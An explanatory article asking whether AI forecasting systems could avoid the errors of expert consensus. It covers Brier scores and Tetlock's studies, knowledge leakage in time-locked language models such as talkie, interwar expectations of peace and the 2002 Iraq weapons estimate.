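# Could AI Forecasters Have Avoided the Errors of Expert Consensus?

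## Expert consensus, forecasting scores and language models

Geopolitical forecasting means estimating how likely future events such as wars, coups, elections and treaties are. Diplomats, intelligence analysts, academics and journalists have long done this, mostly in words ("likely", "cannot rule out") and mostly without anyone checking the results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began checking their forecasts systematically in the 1980s. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also put such questions to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. An AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with a search tool and several combined runs.

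Experts sometimes confidently agree and turn out to be wrong. In 2002 most Western intelligence services judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Language models learn much of what they know about foreign affairs from text that such experts wrote or informed, so an AI forecaster might repeat their mistakes.

### Consensus errors and bad luck

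A consensus error is a wrong judgment that most qualified assessors made with confidence. A surprising outcome does not count as a consensus error if the assessors disagreed or most of them were unsure.

A surprising outcome does not always show that anyone made a mistake. If an analyst gives a coup a 20% chance and it happens, the estimate may still have been right, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. If the analyst had said 2%, the coup would be stronger evidence of a mistake, but still not proof. Only a record of many forecasts can settle the question. If ten unrelated events each had a 20% chance, all ten would happen about once in ten million tries.

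Ten experts who all give the same event a 20% chance provide only one test of their forecasts, which makes consensus errors hard to study. If a hundred confident people fail to predict the same war, their errors may statistically count as a single failure that spread by herding, which means moving one's forecast toward what others say instead of adding one's own evidence. Judging a single case requires checking whether the evidence people had at the time justified their confidence.

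### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Suppose one analyst gives a probability of 0.9 that a country will invade its neighbour this year, another gives 0.6, and no invasion happens. They score 0.81 and 0.36. Both leaned the wrong way, but the more confident analyst's score is more than twice as high. Had the invasion happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than having no opinion.

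Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports f can expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8, the expected score is 0.16 when reporting 0.8 and 0.20 when reporting 1.

A well-calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about three quarters of the events given a 75% chance occur. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). When these officials put a statement at 90%, it was true about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security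 Officials* (2025). A 90% answer on those statements gives an average Brier score of about 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the officials would have scored by answering 50%. Friedman also found that two minutes of training improved their answers significantly.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past situations. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, provides an example. In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock gave forecasters a list of 21 candidates and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 25 years. India, Pakistan and North Korea did so. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so this happened for 5 of the 42 entries, or 12%. A forecaster using this base rate would start near 12% over 25 years for any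 country on such a list, or about half a percent a year, and then adjust for that country's circumstances.

The 12% base rate depends on the comparison group. The list held states with a past or present weapons programme, or at least a plausible capacity for one, and including the rest of the world's two hundred states would push the rate toward zero. Nobody in 1988 had the 12% figure, because it comes from what happened afterwards. Forecasters must estimate base rates from older history and argue about which history counts. A person who gave every country on the list a 12% probability would be well calibrated but unable to tell North Korea from Sweden. That takes a separate skill called discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

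### How often the experts are right

The best-known evidence comes from Tetlock, who until 2003 collected forecasts from 284 people whose work involved political or economic prediction, including political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the total at some 28,000 predictions. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models did better than all the experts.

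The experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained most things through one big idea and were quick to call events certain or impossible, did worse than chance. Those he called foxes, who drew on many sources and often said "maybe", beat chance and sometimes the simple rule. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no such difference.

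People have cited the study as proof that experts know nothing, but Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading. In their later work, specialists on nuclear proliferation forecast better than non-specialists, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 (lower is better). On border changes, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

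The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in *Tackling Tetlock* (2005). Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy, and Caplan argued that these were exactly the questions on which a field had reached a solid consensus. If Caplan is right, Tetlock's famous study measured how experts do where they disagree or are unsure, so it provides little evidence about consensus error.

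The best evidence on the judgments experts make in their regular work, including easy ones, comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines forecasts in reports that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts attached numbers to their forecasts on a scale from 0 to 10, but they left these numbers out of the finished reports. One forecast, for instance, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war in the next six months. Outside experts then coded the outcomes. Of the 1,514 forecasts with a number and a clear outcome, 94% were on the correct side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074.

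That score breaks down into parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The 0.240 is what a person would score by giving every event the overall base rate, the 0.182 is the credit for discrimination, and the 0.016 is the penalty for poor calibration. A base-rate score of 0.240 is close to the maximum of 0.25, so the analysts did not score well merely by forecasting events that almost never happen. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater on the questions that mattered most to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes also tried counting the forecasts they had excluded, which changed the results little. The score was 0.090 with the ambiguous outcomes included, and 0.097 in a separate check that treated vague wording such as "could" as a 50% probability.

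Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the two studies are not comparable. The Canadian forecasts were short-range (96% looked less than a year ahead), while Tetlock's experts did worst on questions that often ran past five years. The Canadian forecasters also answered to sceptical managers, while Tetlock's volunteers were anonymous. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many were easy, and the coders rated difficulty only after the outcomes were known. The last objection is a serious one, although Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support in a larger set of forecasts for the idea that easy topics explained the skill.

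Tetlock and Mellers point out that the Brier score counts every question equally, so an analyst whose only miss was World War III could still have the best score. The Canadian analysts' region and period included the Arab uprisings of early 2011, which almost nobody predicted. The analysts could have missed the uprisings completely and still scored 0.074.

Other countries can add little evidence, because most intelligence organisations do not track their own accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). The American exception was a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. IARPA paid five university-based teams to forecast hundreds of world events and graded them by Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the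 psychologist Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of volunteers, won.

IARPA chose questions whose reasonable probability estimates lay between 10% and 90%, which makes them harder than the questions analysts usually face. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 of the project's forecasts on 344 questions. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. But forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. An hour of training roughly halved the overconfidence of people working alone, from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

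Each year the project picked out its most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters, and the word now covers anyone with a measured record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. About 70% of them kept the status the following year, according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which is too many for luck. (The project used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so one must halve its scores on yes-or-no questions before setting them beside the Canadian ones.)

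Evidence for the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with classified information by 30% is limited, because no data compare superforecasters alone with the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, state that over 139 questions the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence community's internal prediction market, where analysts traded bets on events. But those methods pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, attributes part of the margin to the way the project combined its forecasts. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs.

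### Why a list of failures misleads

The 2002 expert consensus on Iraq is famous because it was wrong. A collection of such cases contains only failures, so it can't show how often experts are wrong.

Comparing AI with experts only on the experts' famous mistakes can badly distort the result, because a machine that did nothing but contradict experts would score very well. Suppose experts make 100 judgments, give 90% to each, and are right on 94. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.058, while a contrarian who always answers 10% scores 0.762. On the six failures alone, the experts score 0.81 and the contrarian scores 0.01.

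A fair comparison therefore starts from a list of questions fixed before the outcomes were known, including the unremarkable cases where the experts were right. Both sides need to answer on the same date, over the same time frame, with equally clear rules for what counts as a yes. If one side's answer combines many forecasts, the other's should too. Raters should also judge each question's difficulty beforehand, though this is hard. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a fatal clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea. If none occurs by the deadline, the question looks easy in hindsight, even if a nervous junior officer nearly started one.

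Much of the testing of AI forecasters has an additional weakness because it relies on backtests, which ask about events that have already been decided. Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model that is supposed to forecast it.

### How an AI forecaster is built

Developers build AI forecasters from language models, which are trained on books, news, academic papers and web text up to a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model can answer a question with a probability on its own, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats this single question and answer as the simplest kind of forecasting system. In more elaborate systems, the model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a calculation, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it produces a probability. Searching lets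 it use news from after the cutoff. Xu and colleagues caution that these extra steps are not in themselves evidence that the forecasts are more accurate.

Most systems then run the model several times and combine the answers, for instance by averaging them. As with human forecasters, this helps because random errors cancel. Tetlock and colleagues note that plain averaging works best when forecasters have roughly the same information and differ only by noise. Runs of one model come close to this because they share the same training, so averaging removes the scatter but not a bias common to every run. Different models may also share biases, though to a lesser extent, depending on their error correlation, which is the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same questions in the same direction.

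### Inheritance and correction

Whether an AI forecaster could have avoided a consensus error depends on what it adopts from expert writing and what could make its forecasts differ from that writing.

A language model could inherit the errors of expert consensus through its training. In the first stage it learns to predict words, and a confident, mistaken article teaches it to do that as well as a correct one. If nearly everything written about a country before a certain date assumed it would not go to war, a model trained only on that material would presumably assume so too. But the text also includes dissenting views, accounts of centuries of earlier wars from which to draw base rates, and long inquests into previous intelligence failures. Researchers can study whether the consensus or this other material has more influence by using a time-locked model, which is trained only on text written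 before a chosen date.

The most direct way to correct expert errors in a model is outcome training, which rewards the model for probabilities that match what later happened, regardless of who predicted it. A crowd forecast, the combined probability from many people on a forecasting platform or in a prediction market, can also move a model away from the specialists' view, unless the crowd has simply followed them. Search can move a model away from that view by finding evidence the commentators have discounted, such as troop movements. It may also find the commentators' own opinions, and a model that shifts its estimate toward them is herding, much as a junior analyst would.

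## A language model trained only on text from before 1931

Testing whether an AI forecaster would have shared a past consensus error is hard because current language models are trained on text that describes how past crises ended. If someone asks a model today how likely a second world war looked in 1930, its answer draws on more than eighty years of writing about that war. Nobody can tell how much of the answer the model could have derived from the evidence available in 1930.

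### Why telling a model to forget fails

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the answers were probably in every model's training data. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so their answers could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and compared their Brier scores on the two groups. If the instruction had worked, the scores would have been about equal.

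The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn more in training about events that get heavy news coverage. If so, a major war would be among the hardest events for a model to disregard.

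The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues checked this. Human forecasters on Metaculus, judged by their predictions in each question's first two weeks, scored almost the same on both groups, with 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff a few months later, scored 0.136. On questions that postdated both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek. These checks make leakage the most likely explanation.

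Reading a model's written reasoning usually does not reveal the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of the texts mentioned nothing after the pretended date, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the others (0.067). Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and listed parliamentary ratifications it was not supposed to know about. When asked a similar question about an event after its cutoff, whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025, it worked from the usual rate of signings and answered 67%, but no country signed that month.

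In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of knowledge an instruction can suppress. They wrote 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who was the US president in a given year, 303 about words whose meanings had shifted, and 689 about events that a later event had altered. One question in the last set asked what year the Tokyo Olympics took place, with a pretended cutoff of 2018. The right answer for that cutoff is 2020, since nobody in 2018 could foresee the pandemic that moved the Games to 2021. Across three models, the instruction produced the earlier answer 82.5% of the time for facts and 70.0% for word meanings, but only 19.2% for events altered by a later one.

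On the questions about altered events, reasoning models did much better: DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 20% or below. Li and colleagues found reasoning models worse at feigning ignorance, but the two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues counted how often the model switched to the answer that fitted the earlier date, and reasoning can help with that, for instance by working out that the Olympics come every four years. Li and colleagues measured whether the model's probabilities were suspiciously accurate. Forecasting depends on those probabilities, and knowledge of later events can still bias them even when a model gives the right answer for the pretended date.

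Historians have a similar difficulty. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth note in *History LLMs* that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot un-know the Second World War. One solution is to ask a model only about events after its knowledge cutoff, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) requires, but that rules out every historical case. The alternative is to use a model trained only on text from before the outcome.

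### How developers build time-locked models

Developers have to train a time-locked model from scratch, because fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on a smaller set of examples) doesn't reliably remove what it has already learned. The table compares four projects. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

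| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT (12 models) | One for each year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens of web pages each |
| Ranke-4B (5 models) | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens, mostly books |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |

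The first difficulty is dating the text. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot contain news from 2016. Old books and newspapers lack this guarantee because libraries scanned them long after publication and sometimes catalogued them wrongly. According to a forum exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), the Ranke-4B team uses the latest date when sources disagree and drops documents whose date is marked as doubtful in the source.

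Even careful filtering can let later text through. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *A Language Model from 1913* that their model, TypewriterLM, had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. They traced this to a periodical on American mineral resources. The catalogue gave only the year the series began, 1882, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in a similar way, from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

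Scanning errors are another problem. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found in *Introducing talkie* that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

The model then has to learn to hold a conversation, because a newly trained model only continues text. Developers usually teach this with examples written by people or other AI systems, which would bring modern knowledge back in. Yan and colleagues therefore had a modern model build question-and-answer pairs using only words from a document of the right year and a list of connecting words. The developers of TypewriterLM restricted its answers in a similar way, although Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the first thousand questions.

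DatedGPT also tests how much hindsight helps. Yan and colleagues had their models label 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and simulated trading on the labels. When each year's headlines were labeled by a model trained on text ending the year before, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) was 3.20. When the 2024 model, which had read about the period in question, labeled all the headlines, the ratio was 3.65. The models were nearly identical in design, so hindsight is the likely cause of the difference.

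DatedGPT's developers intended it for finance. Luo and colleagues report that other families of financial models go back to 2000, but the largest of these models has 4 billion parameters and is far less capable than the strongest current systems. A model trained only on text from before 1931 faces a harder limit, because its developers can only find and transcribe more of the text that survives.

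### What talkie answered about a second world war

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released the language model talkie in April 2026. Radford was the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018. The three chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States. The date also falls between the two world wars, so people soon asked the model about the second.

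The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reported one such exchange. Asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and the nations had turned to peaceful pursuits. But it also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe, and it named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as places where fighting might break out. It added that a spark might come at any moment.

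Japan seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931, less than nine months after talkie's cutoff, and the two countries were in full-scale war from 1937. Italy joined Germany's invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. The reported answer did not mention Germany and Poland, whose border dispute started the European war in 1939, though newspapers were already covering it before the cutoff. In August 1930 a German minister, Gottfried Treviranus, publicly called for the border to change, and his speech provoked anger in Poland and in the French press.

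The answer is too vague to score as a forecast. It gave no probability or date, and the question had no deadline. A reader could praise it by quoting the flashpoints or mock it by quoting the first sentence.

### What people expected in 1930

Britain's Ten Year Rule is the best-known official expression of the interwar expectation of peace. In August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed services to plan on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* adds that the services were to assume they would need no expeditionary force for such a war. In February 1924 the prime minister confirmed the instruction in Parliament, with the qualification that the services should be able to expand their trained units in an emergency (Hansard 1924).

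In 1928 Winston Churchill, who ran the Treasury, made the assumption permanent, so the ten years began again every day. The government cancelled the rule in March 1932, after Japan attacked Manchuria and Shanghai.

The 1919 instruction proved correct, since no great war came before it expired in August 1929. The rolling version was wrong from September 1929 onward, because Britain went to war with Germany on 3 September 1939. On the last day of 1930, when talkie's training text ends, the rule implied that there would be no great war before the end of 1940.

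The rule is weaker evidence of officials' beliefs than it looks. It was a budgeting instruction, and Churchill used it to hold down the services' spending requests. A government that sees a 20% chance of war can still plan for peace if it judges full preparation too expensive. The end of the war itself also explains much of the steep fall in defence spending after 1919, from £692 million to £115 million in two years.

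There were other signs of optimism. In 1928 the major powers signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and in 1930 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, was promoting a federal union of Europe. In September 1931, a week before Japan moved into Manchuria, Britain's chief representative at the League of Nations, Viscount Cecil, told the League that there was not "the slightest prospect of any war", according to History Learning Site, though other accounts word the remark differently.

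Still, opinion was divided. The heads of Britain's army, navy and air force complained with growing irritation that the rule had left all three services badly short of what they needed. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), the economist John Maynard Keynes had warned that impoverishing central Europe would lead to a conflict worse than the one just ended. The naval journalist Hector Bywater published a novel in 1925 about a coming war between Japan and the United States. Even if most officials expected peace, it is debatable whether they were confident enough for this to count as a consensus error.

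"Unlikely" may also not have been a bad answer in 1930. Between 1815 and 1930 only one war had drawn in all of Europe's great powers, which gives a base rate of roughly 8% per decade. Counting every war between great powers, such as the Crimean, Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, gives at least six wars and a base rate nearer 40%. Most of those wars stayed limited, so the higher figure overstates the chance of a world war. A careful forecaster could have chosen any figure between the two and still called a second world war unlikely.

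### Why surprise is not a forecast

Levine and colleagues, who developed talkie, tried to measure how well it anticipated the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how surprising each was to the model. They got the idea from work on language and time at the company Calcifer Computing, which Brandon Duderstadt and a colleague published as *A Model of the Language Process* (2026).

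The calculation rests on what a language model does at every step, which is to give a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole description, P. The surprise is then:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂(P) ÷ length in bytes

If the model gives a token a probability of one half, that token adds 1 bit of surprise, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. Dividing the total by the length in bytes (a byte is about one letter of English text) allows a fair comparison of long and short descriptions.

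Levine and colleagues averaged the results by decade and found that surprise rose after 1930, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran the same test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. For the basic version of talkie, before its conversational training, surprise averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. Llama 3.1, a modern model trained on text about nearly all the events, showed no such rise over the centuries.

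This is good evidence that the cutoff is real, but we can learn very little from it about the model's foresight. At those averages, a 100-letter description of a later event is about a hundred trillion times less probable to talkie than one of an earlier event. No sensible forecaster thinks the probabilities of the events themselves differ by that much. The figure measures how well the model can guess the exact wording, and much of the wording of later decades was new. Talkie would assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite or a computer even if it could have forecast the event.

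A forecast compares an event with its alternatives, which the surprise test does not do. "Germany invades Poland" and "Poland invades Germany" use nearly the same words and might get similar scores, though only the first happened. The list also contains only events that took place, so a model that gave low surprise scores to every imaginable war would do very well on it, much as a contrarian does well on a list of the experts' failures.

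The timing of the rise is also hard to interpret. Surprise was highest for the 1950s and 1960s, but the 1930s and 1940s shared more of their vocabulary and public figures with talkie's training text, and some text about them had leaked into it. The lower surprise for those decades therefore doesn't necessarily show that talkie could partly predict their events.

A critic writing in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, on the history blog Active History, objects that the developers assert talkie's predictive ability without evidence that would let other researchers reproduce the experiment. The objection goes a little too far on reproducibility, since Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with events they chose themselves, but it is right about prediction. Levine and colleagues presented the test as an early attempt and promised further evaluations of how forecasting improves with model size and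 worsens for more distant events.

### Did talkie inherit its period's view?

When asked about a second world war, talkie predicted peace. This fits the idea that a model absorbs the consensus of the text it reads, because talkie's training text came from a period when officials mostly planned for peace. But the answer is weak evidence that talkie inherited its prediction from that consensus.

The evidence is one reported chat answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different reply each time. The case for inheritance is much stronger if talkie answers "no" 95 times in 100 than if it does so 55 times. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

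Talkie's developers also used modern AI models to train it. They began its conversational training with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well its replies followed instructions, and trained it further on artificial conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that using modern models inevitably shaped Talkie in anachronistic ways. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in bullet-point lists.

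This training could have affected the answer about war. Modern assistants tend to give an answer and then qualify it, and talkie's "no" followed by a list of dangers fits that pattern. A judge with information about the war that began in 1939 might also have favored replies that mentioned some danger. Neither effect is proven, but researchers could check by having the basic version, which is publicly available and had no modern teacher, complete sentences about the coming decade.

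Some text from after 1930 also leaked into talkie's training data. According to its developers, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the order that followed, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leak seems to be small. Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version about 1,025 well-known events after 1930, and its answers showed knowledge of 0.9% of them, or about nine. No answer gave both the correct year and correct details.

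Leaked text about the war would push the model toward expecting a war, so leakage cannot explain why its answer was "no". But leakage could explain the flashpoints, since an account of the 1930s would mention Japan and China early on. This makes the warning weaker evidence of foresight.

Talkie is also a small model with poor recall of its own period. In the same test, it gave the right year and some correct detail for only 34.5% of 719 well-known events before its cutoff. A forecaster who could recall only a third of the major events since 1700 would struggle to estimate base rates. Talkie's developers said their next step was a model on the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. So if talkie's forecasts repeated the optimism of 1930, a more capable model trained on the same text might still avoid that error.

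Talkie also does not necessarily reflect opinion in 1930 specifically. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, notes that talkie's training text runs from 1831 to 1930 and that the model is only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. When The Decoder's reporter asked it to describe 2026, talkie predicted steamships that would take ten days from London to New York, though the fastest liners of 1930 crossed the Atlantic in about five. Its remark about the madness of 1914–1918 clearly comes from after the First World War, but its general confidence in progress could be Victorian.

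### The forecasting test nobody has run

No one seems to have systematically tested talkie, TypewriterLM or Ranke-4B on forecasting. Luo and colleagues list forecasting past events as future work. Göttlich and colleagues, the makers of Ranke-4B, mention election forecasting as one purpose of such models but report no scores. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 and reviews similar projects, cites surprise curves for TypewriterLM and talkie. The most careful experiment with talkie so far, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), is about morality. Its participants questioned the model, then predicted whether it would judge each of twelve situations good, bad or neither.

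A proper test would need several hundred questions with deadlines, such as whether two named countries would be at war by the end of 1935. The researchers would have to choose the questions without favouring events that became famous, perhaps by taking every pair of neighbouring states. The model would give a probability for each question by comparing "yes" with "no" over many runs. The researchers would then compare its Brier score with the scores of a simple base rate and of forecasts drawn from newspapers and official papers of the same date. If the model had inherited the commentators' errors, its errors would match theirs more closely than the base rate's.

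Ranke-4B suits this kind of test best, because its five versions share a design and differ mainly in the cutoff date of their training text. According to daily.dev, the cutoffs include 1929, 1933 and 1939. Researchers could ask these three versions for the probability of a European war within ten years, then see how much it rises from one cutoff to the next and whether it rises before or after published opinion changes.

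## Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies recorded how confident they were in their judgments about whether Saddam Hussein's Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, meaning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Few interwar officials had recorded how sure they were that peace would last. Investigators later settled the question about Iraq's weapons. It concerned the present, but answering it in 2002 was in effect forecasting what a search of the country would find.

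In September 2002, while it was debating military action, Congress asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment for policy makers, on Iraq's weapons programmes. The Senate's intelligence committee notes in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* that the agencies had never devoted an estimate to the subject before. They produced this one within weeks.

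### The estimate and its dissents

In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons and wrote that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents. They also admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

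The agencies attached confidence levels to some of these judgments, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces them. The table lists them beside the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the March 2003 invasion. Those findings come from the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission chaired by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge.

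| Confidence | Judgment in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| High | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | No biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones |
| High | Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes | No nuclear revival after 1991 and no credible sign of new chemical production; the missile judgment was right |
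| High | Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of acquiring enough fissile material | Iraq's ability to rebuild its programme had decayed since 1991 |
| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but will probably have one by 2007 to 2009 | No programme that could have produced one |
| Low | When Saddam would use such weapons, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda | No stockpiles to use or share |

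The agencies' level of confidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme is unclear. They listed continuing nuclear work under high confidence, but the WMD Commission says they had moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its programme.

Two agencies dissented on nuclear matters. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, though it did not conclude that Iraq had no programme. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department disputed only the most important piece of evidence, the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to import. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Energy's analysts thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets, but they still agreed that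 Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The agencies settled the dispute over the tubes by voting. Roughly ten agencies had one vote each, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), so the Energy Department, which was responsible for developing American centrifuges, had no more say than agencies without that experience. But specialists were also split. The Army's experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. According to an insider's account in National Review, engineers who had built centrifuges told the CIA that the tubes were better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for 81-millimetre rockets. They matched the dimensions and material of the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

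The judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was a clear consensus error. The agencies made it with high confidence, and none recorded a dissent in the key judgments. The nuclear judgment is a weaker example because the agencies best placed to assess the tubes and the uranium reports had objected.

### Why contrary evidence made no difference

The WMD Commission does not blame analysts for suspecting that Iraq had hidden weapons. Saddam had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had expected, and they did not want to underestimate Iraq again.

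The commission criticised analysts for turning this suspicion into a presumption. Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons and took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story. This reasoning let analysts count almost any fact about the tubes as support for their theory.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, had earlier investigated for the CIA why it failed to see that the shah of Iran might fall. According to a CIA memo quoted in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2011), years of fruitless searches for biological weapons facilities meant that Iraq had hidden them well. Jervis also describes evidence that nobody followed up. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological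 material, but the public heard that the programmes were continuing. Before the war, the agencies tried to question Iraqi scientists around the world. They learned little, and no one considered whether this was because the scientists had little to report.

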